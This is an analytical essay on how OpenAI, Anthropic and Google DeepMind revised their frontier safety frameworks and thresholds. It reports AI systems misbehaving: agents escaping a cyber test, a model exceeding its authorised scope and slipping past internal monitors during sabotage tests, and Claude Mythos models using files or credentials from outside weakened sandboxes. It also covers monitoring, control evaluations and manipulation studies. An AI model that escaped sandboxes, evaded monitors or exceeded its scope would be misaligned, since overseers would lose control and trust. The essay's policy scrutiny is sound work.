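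Even if the Financial Times was right, the change would not have breached version 2. In that version, OpenAI gives formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a board committee. But the advisory group depends on the people who run the tests. The three subjects the spokesperson mentioned are the three Tracked Categories. The spokesperson did not name anyone responsible for Research Categories such as self-replication or sandbagging, though the statement was only a short reply to a reporter.

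### The rewrite OpenAI announced

Press reports on 18 August said OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI itself used the word "evolve" and said it needed an approach that would build on the framework and extend beyond it. The changes would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. OpenAI also intended to involve outside organisations. It did not mention adding or removing any risk categories.

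Extending the framework to training would fill a gap. Version 2 mainly covers models that OpenAI is about to deploy. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. At High cyber capability, it requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The agents escaped during the ExploitGym test, and it is doubtful whether such a test counts as deployment.

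OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its framework by 18 November, when version 2 was 19 months old. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but not necessarily to change it. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the meantime, OpenAI described parts of its new approach in separate posts. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices but did not make clear whether this would be a new Preparedness Framework or another document.

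By November the process had three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then staff use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which sounds weaker than version 2 of the framework, under which the group reviews every covered deployment. However, the new reviews also extend to earlier stages.

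Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a limit. They left open how anyone would enforce this.

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, Altman and Brockman's proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A model could therefore reach a limit because of its general ability, before anyone had shown that it was dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. This might catch risks that no category covers yet. But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.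 InfoCom also noted that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

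Exceeding authorised scope does not fit any of the three Tracked Categories, because they measure what a model can do in a particular field, not what it tends to do when given a task. For example, an agent told to correct one file might also change the settings of a company's server, which would exceed its scope even if the change took no special skill. Deceiving testers would not belong in a Tracked Category either, because deception falls under Undermining Safeguards.

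Version 2 applies indirectly if GPT-6.1 Astra is about as good at hacking as the model it was meant to replace. OpenAI would then need safeguards against misalignment. It could argue that they are sufficient because the model reliably follows instructions, but evidence that the model oversteps its instructions would undermine that argument. OpenAI could still rely on other arguments, such as the strength of its monitoring. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a good reason to delay the release but probably did not require it to.

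Four weeks before the report, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If the report is right, OpenAI could not assume that the next model would keep that improvement and would have to test each model again. Version 2 of the framework also sets no threshold for how far a model may exceed its authorised scope.

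OpenAI addressed this kind of behaviour in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October. The new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the rules and includes honesty among its five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully meet the revised rules.

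## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from self-replication to automated research

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, more than any other developer. The first, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate itself. Anthropic dropped that rule a year later, and its most demanding threshold now concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold. By then it had withdrawn its promise to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind. It also had no threshold for cyberattacks, one of the three risks OpenAI tracks.

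### Self-replication as a stopgap

In version 1.0, an AI Safety Level (ASL) was both a class of models and the set of safeguards they needed. One threshold was a level of autonomous replication and adaptation, and any model that reached it would automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic tested for it with placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and hurry to prepare stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them yet. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that a model at the original level would not need ASL-3 safeguards.

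OpenAI gave a similar reason, an immature threat model, when it demoted self-replication six months later. Anthropic's demotion to a checkpoint was milder, since it still obliged the company to do something about the model in question. Anthropic has since dropped the checkpoint. Self-replication appears only in the changelog of version 3.4, and the closest current threshold concerns misaligned models with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge".

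Version 2.0 also added the first AI research threshold, for systems that can "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic feared that such systems could improve AI faster than the company could assess the new risks.

Anthropic also changed its approach to testing, though less visibly. In 2023 it had fixed parts of its method in advance, including a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level. From version 2.0, its staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

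Commenters in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, disagreed about how much this left to the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models. One correctly replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either. As the same commenter said, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, do only approve or reject a report on whether the model is below the thresholds, but approving the report is the decision that matters.

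On its version-history page, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without revising the policy, skipped some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and, in one field, not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Anthropic addressed two of the four shortcomings by loosening the rules, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and making the buffer an aspiration instead of a requirement.

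### New thresholds in version 2.1

Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a second weapons threshold. The existing threshold, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), covered a danger spread over many users. A model would reach the new threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would cross the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own aims and explain how it had dealt with those risks.

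In the same changelog entry, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It said capability thresholds are not neatly grouped by level, and committed to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On the version-history page, it mentioned only the new commitment. Unlike the new commitment, the old one would have made Anthropic define ASL-4 before it had a model whose release depended on the definition.

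### Version 2.2, eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Before then, the only people Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and state-compromised insiders of any skill level. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 safeguards.

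Anthropic called the revision minor and did not connect it with the launch in either of its notes on the change. Given the dates, readers may suspect that the company weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Any weakness in its defences against skilled employees would have counted against the company under the old footnote but not under the new one.

Anthropic gave reasons for the change. In its threat model for weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft of the model's weights. It also said few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. For AI research, the danger was that the model would commit sabotage inside the company, which generally does not require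 theft.

The point about sabotage is convincing. The argument about weapons is weaker, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online, and then anyone with enough computing power could run the model without safeguards. Such a theft may well be less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic can fix a jailbreak and could not get the weights back.

### Version 3.0 separates plans from recommendations

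Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens, like Version 2.1, by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the company had the required safeguards in place.

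Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company rewrote the whole policy and separated the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The table summarises both as they stand in version 3.4.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
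|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same holds for well-funded, well-staffed groups |
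| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk | Models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and its own safeguards | Neither state-backed users, company insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

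For novel weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security at about SL4, the second-highest grade on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In its own plan for that threshold, Anthropic commits only to protections as strong as ASL-3. Readers can now see how far its firm plans fall short of what it believes would be needed, which they could not when the company promised to do everything necessary. But the company can now do less than it believes is needed for safety without breaking its policy.

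Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only as names for its existing safeguards. For future models, it no longer lists specific controls, an approach it found too rigid, and instead sets out what a developer should be able to argue.

### Why Anthropic says it cannot pause alone

Anthropic described the difficulty as a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The developer that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

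*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a response from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts much of this. GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without taking adequate countermeasures.

Stelling and colleagues had already found a related problem in 2025: several developers measured their risk relative to competitors. If each company only has to be about as safe as the others, they can all become less safe together. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

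Anthropic's policy still includes two promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

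Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were level with one careful rival and one careless one, because it would be neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by safe competitors. A pause would be hardest in a situation like this, but perhaps also most valuable. The promises are narrower still because Anthropic uses "highly capable" only for models that cross the automated research threshold. They would not trigger a delay for a model that could design a new pathogen but did little for AI research.

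Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these scenarios applies, so by default it can go ahead. OpenAI's clause on rivals has the opposite default, requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards unless it has confirmed that a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. The collective action argument would equally support a clause like OpenAI's, such as a promise by Anthropic to pause unless it had good evidence that a less careful developer was about to overtake it.

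In version 3.1, published in April 2026 after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so. On the scale of firmness Zhu uses, "consider" is two levels below the "will" in the promises about competitors.

### What Anthropic has to publish

Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with new reporting duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Each report must cover the threats, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk.

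The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies impose anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all employees with regular clearance as before. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions, and Anthropic must now tell the public where it has redacted something.

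GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still largely rely on what Anthropic says about itself. Anthropic also only has to explain its decisions, so it can still proceed if a report finds a high risk.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but "not hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for jailbreaks in its weapons safeguards and comparing the results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards. Such goals can prompt action sooner than a promise about distant thresholds, but Anthropic can also drop or soften them without revising the policy. It promises only to "strive" not to weaken a goal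 merely because it cannot reach it.

### Cyber operations lose their place

From version 2.0 of its policy onward, Anthropic kept cyber operations on a list of capabilities that were under investigation and did not yet have clear thresholds. The list resembled OpenAI's later Research Categories, although OpenAI already had firm thresholds for cyberattacks.

Version 3 has neither the list nor a cyber threshold. Anthropic did not mention the removal in its announcement or in the changelog entry for version 3.0, which only describes a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement.

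Anthropic may have left cyberattacks out because it set a high bar for catastrophe. It applies the term to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most cyberattacks would fall below Anthropic's bar, but one that shut down power grids in several countries might not. Anthropic has not explained why it left such cases out.

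Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability and restricts them. On 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it published its *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both had stronger cyber capabilities than any model Anthropic had released before. Everyone could use Fable, but its safeguards stopped it from doing certain cyber and biology tasks. Only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos directly. Anthropic reported the cyber results separately from its evaluations under the policy and had no level at which to rate them.

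Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the next model, released on 9 November. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor in early use, though Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust.

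If those blocks had mostly stopped legitimate work, this was an improvement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that it could find roughly twice as many flaws with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1. This shows why a developer might hesitate to set a threshold for a skill that defenders need as much as attackers do. But Anthropic now sets its cyber restrictions by its own judgement at each launch. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold that removing them would violate, although Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has legal duties to meet.

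### CB-1 and CB-2

The weapons thresholds in version 3 cover only chemical and biological weapons, while the earlier CBRN thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. Anthropic did not list its change in the changelog.

Anthropic calls the two remaining levels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

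CB-2 covers new weapons. Anthropic revised it in version 3.3, in May 2026, to better match the threat it was worried about. It based the threshold on the idea that a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take the place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The test is whether, with the model's help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could design, test, produce and spread an agent at least as destructive as COVID-19.

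Suppose such a team could already manage every step except keeping a new pathogen stable in the air. A model that solved that problem as well as the best specialist would probably meet the definition, because the team would no longer need to recruit one, but a model that only saved the team a few months of reading would not. In cases between these, testers must judge how much of a specialist's contribution the model can replace. This is hard because they can't realistically test the whole process and such specialists are by definition scarce.

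Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model's help to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date serves the same purpose as OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

In the September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, with "some uncertainty", not CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic again found that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Anthropic kept strict biology safeguards on the public version, which blocks most biology research tasks.

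By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low, after disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. It rated the risk low again for Mythos 5.2. That model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

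This is a large improvement, but the new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. That suspicion may partly explain its good behaviour. Anthropic accepts that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

### What counts as doubling the pace of AI research

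Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold more often than any of its other thresholds. The table gives the key wording. For versions before 3.4, this wording comes from Anthropic's notes on its revisions.

| Version | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | "can significantly advance AI development" | A single threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | "fully automate entry-level AI research work"; "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Two thresholds |
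| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The entry-level threshold disappears |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | No revision noted | None |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", in a trend likely to bring "even greater acceleration" | A steady or slowing pace does not count |

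Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, just as it was finding the threshold hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised the previous year.

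The new misalignment threshold, which covers sabotage by models that a company relies on heavily, keeps part of the old safeguard. But doing the work of a junior researcher is no longer enough for a model to cross a threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as twice as much progress in a year as before.

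In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years of such progress would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that achieved this in one year would have doubled its pace.

Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to meet the threshold, since they also need computing power and time to run experiments. Readers had pointed out that version 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling, and Anthropic chose the one that is harder to reach. Anthropic said on its website that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog.

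Version 3.4 also clarified what a doubling in the pace of progress is measured against. If good ideas become harder to find, progress without AI tools could fall to half its former pace, while progress with them stays the same. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but nobody would see an acceleration. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

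Anthropic's reason was that it wants to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and a steady trend gives little reason to expect one. This fits the threshold's purpose. But a company on such a trend would already depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand much less of the research than before. The threshold does not cover that danger, though the misalignment threshold may.

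### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic revised its account of this threshold twice in the weeks before its shares went on sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

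The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, nevertheless found that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of research across the company. But Mowshowitz wrote that readers were "being gaslit" about the automated research finding.

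In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed that part of the report without redactions, used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and the difference is probably too small to measure reliably. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

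Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement also detects faster progress late, and it requires a fivefold pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold should therefore give an earlier warning, although the two companies measure progress from different baselines. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. According to Zinner, METR listed forecasts for future models among the topics it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster.

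Meeting the threshold has milder consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which promises to halt development at its Critical level. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It had done part of what it planned before it declared the threshold met, having started its security projects by April and completed its work on jailbreaks in October. In the November filing it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

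The policy's wording makes it unclear whether Anthropic must now consider a delay. Its promises about competitors apply when it has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not. The promises might apply if the future models it has in mind are only months away, but Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name those models or say when it expects them. Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence that it was ahead of every rival, or strong evidence that every rival was containing the risk. A clear lead would be hard to show, because OpenAI had reported an automated research intern two months before Anthropic's statement.

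The timing also drew criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, condemned Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI in a statement on 18 November. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reported that Anthropic's founders had also acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI capabilities.

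Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027. In it, the company must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to the industry. If the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic redacts so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions, the policy requires a full external review.

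## Google DeepMind's changes to autonomy, misalignment and manipulation

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. In the first revision, it dropped self-replication and added the risk of a model undermining human control. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, it added harmful manipulation. It has also removed the figure that was originally in its threshold for AI research. The latest version, 3.1, is stricter than its predecessor in several ways, but Google DeepMind also removed a misalignment level without saying so.

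### Seven levels in every version

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It also sets an alert threshold before each CCL to identify when a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The table lists the CCLs in all four versions of the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Risk | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
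|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | None | None | None |
| Weapons | Bio amateur enablement 1; bio expert enablement 1 | CBRN uplift 1 | CBRN uplift 1 | CBRN uplift 1; CBRN tracked level |
| Cyberattack | Cyber autonomy 1; cyber enablement 1 | Cyber autonomy 1; cyber uplift 1 | Cyber uplift 1 | Cyber uplift 1 |
| AI research | Machine learning R&D 1 and 2 | Uplift 1; autonomy 1 | Acceleration 1; automation 1 | Acceleration 1; automation 1 |
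| Misalignment | None | Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 | Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2, as illustrations | Stealth and situational awareness tracked level |
| Manipulation | None | None | Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) |

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both have seven levels, but the kinds of level changed. Two of the seven in version 3.0 were only illustrations, and two in version 3.1 belong to a new and lower class, the Tracked Capability Levels.

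Google DeepMind dropped some levels without explanation. In version 1.0, one biological level covered a model that helps someone with a PhD develop a new threat. In version 2.0, the company extended the category to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but kept only a level for people with few resources. Two months later, OpenAI stopped counting help to experts towards its High level. By version 3.0, Google DeepMind had also dropped its level for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. It had noted earlier that people with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, so it may no longer have considered them severe enough to include.

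### What became of the autonomy level

Autonomy level 1 closely resembled the self-replication ability in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model would reach it if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run "additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google DeepMind was mainly concerned about misuse. Somebody could give such a model a harmful task, and the operation could grow without running short of money or computers. The company warned that such misuse might be especially difficult to constrain.

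Nine months later, Google DeepMind removed the level. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it wrote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that a model at this level would need no extra safeguards on deployment, and that security at the second of RAND's five levels would be enough. The company did not mention the removal in its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

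The point about misalignment is partly right. A misaligned model would have to get past Google's oversight before it could rent servers elsewhere. The new levels measure whether it could get past that oversight, but not whether it could then earn enough to pay for the servers.

The point about misuse is harder to accept. In May 2024, version 1.0 of the framework counted autonomy among the four areas where future models seemed most likely to pose severe risks, and Google DeepMind did not say what had changed in its threat models since then. Suppose a fraudster has a model run investment scams, rent servers with the proceeds and install copies of itself on them. The misalignment levels do not apply, because the model is obeying its operator even though it is deceiving its victims.

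Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) reported in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had already built a set of tests with particular emphasis on autonomous agents and tried it on its own models, so difficulty of testing does not seem to have been the problem.

Anthropic had reduced its self-replication threshold to a checkpoint in October 2024, and OpenAI made self-replication a Research Category in April 2025, so all three companies gave up the threshold within six months. Google DeepMind went furthest. It kept neither a checkpoint nor a promise of research, and in version 3.0 it also dropped the footnote.

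### Models that undermine human control

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind mentioned misaligned AI only as a risk it might add later. Version 2.0 added a risk the company called deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The company said it did not know how likely this was but wanted the field to prepare for it.

Both levels concerned instrumental reasoning, which here means working out what steps would serve a goal. A model would reach Level 1 if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company would then use an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. A model would reach Level 2 when this monitoring was no longer enough.

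Google DeepMind also described how a developer could argue that a model was safe. At first, the developer could show that the model was incapable of undermining control. Once that argument failed, the developer would have to use a control evaluation to show that the monitor worked. In a control evaluation, testers check whether the safeguards would catch a model trying to get around them. If neither argument held, the model had reached Level 2, and the company said it was still researching what to do then.

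Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) softened the company's approach to misalignment. It called the misalignment section "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. In February the company had said it believed a monitor was an effective mitigation, but version 3.0 called it "one possible mitigation". The new version also left out the two-step argument. The levels kept their names and nearly all their wording.

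In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the same revision as an expansion. It did expand the framework in one respect, because Google DeepMind now required a safety case before large-scale internal deployment of a model that had reached one of its AI research levels. Misalignment would be especially dangerous in such a model because staff might rely on it to build its successors. But a model could be good at deception while falling well short of those levels, and version 3.0 required nothing specific for that model.

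This gap probably did not matter yet. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The company concluded that the model had reached neither level.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) renames Level 1 the Stealth and Situational Awareness level and adds commitments for when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind will periodically assess the model's remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security infrastructure. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

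The new rule has weaknesses. Level 1 used to be a CCL, the class for severe harm, but is now a Tracked Capability Level, the class for harm that is "significant but not severe". Its definition has hardly changed, so Google DeepMind now puts a model that might significantly undermine human control in the lower class. The company may also accept such a model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. But a model reaches this level partly by being good at recognising its surroundings, and good behaviour in tests is least reliable as evidence when a model may know it is being tested. Anthropic faced this difficulty with Mythos 5.2.

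Google DeepMind dropped Level 2. In its changelog, it wrote that it had merged misalignment with AI research into one risk domain, but it did not mention dropping the level. Level 2 marked the point at which reading a model's reasoning is no longer enough. In OpenAI's experience, Astra sometimes got past internal monitors when told to commit sabotage unnoticed, which suggests that a developer needs such a marker.

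### The harmful manipulation level

A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory, but a model that reaches it needs a safety case before external release. Reaching one of the misalignment levels in the same version has no consequences under the framework.

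The level is narrower than OpenAI's old persuasion category. OpenAI counted fixed texts as well as conversations, while Google DeepMind's definition refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model". That seems to exclude large numbers of false articles that people read without interacting with the model. Google DeepMind also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so its category does not clearly cover a model that manipulates people for its own aims.

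In version 3.0 the company recommended RAND's second security level for such models because it expected the harm to develop relatively slowly and thought society could defend itself. OpenAI had used a similar argument to justify leaving persuasion out of its framework. Google DeepMind used it only to decide how closely developers should guard a model's weights.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives the main account of the tests. Participants first state their attitude on a subject. Researchers then randomly assign them to a group without AI, a group with an AI model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a group with a model that steers them without such instructions. Afterwards, participants state their attitude again and make a choice that shows whether their behaviour has also changed. In the finance studies, for instance, they make decisions in simulated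 investment scenarios.

The researchers measured efficacy, which is whether the model changes minds, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. They ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The models used manipulative tactics most when told to, and were least effective on health, which the studies tested through preferences for dietary supplements. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so low efficacy on supplements is little evidence of low efficacy on investments.

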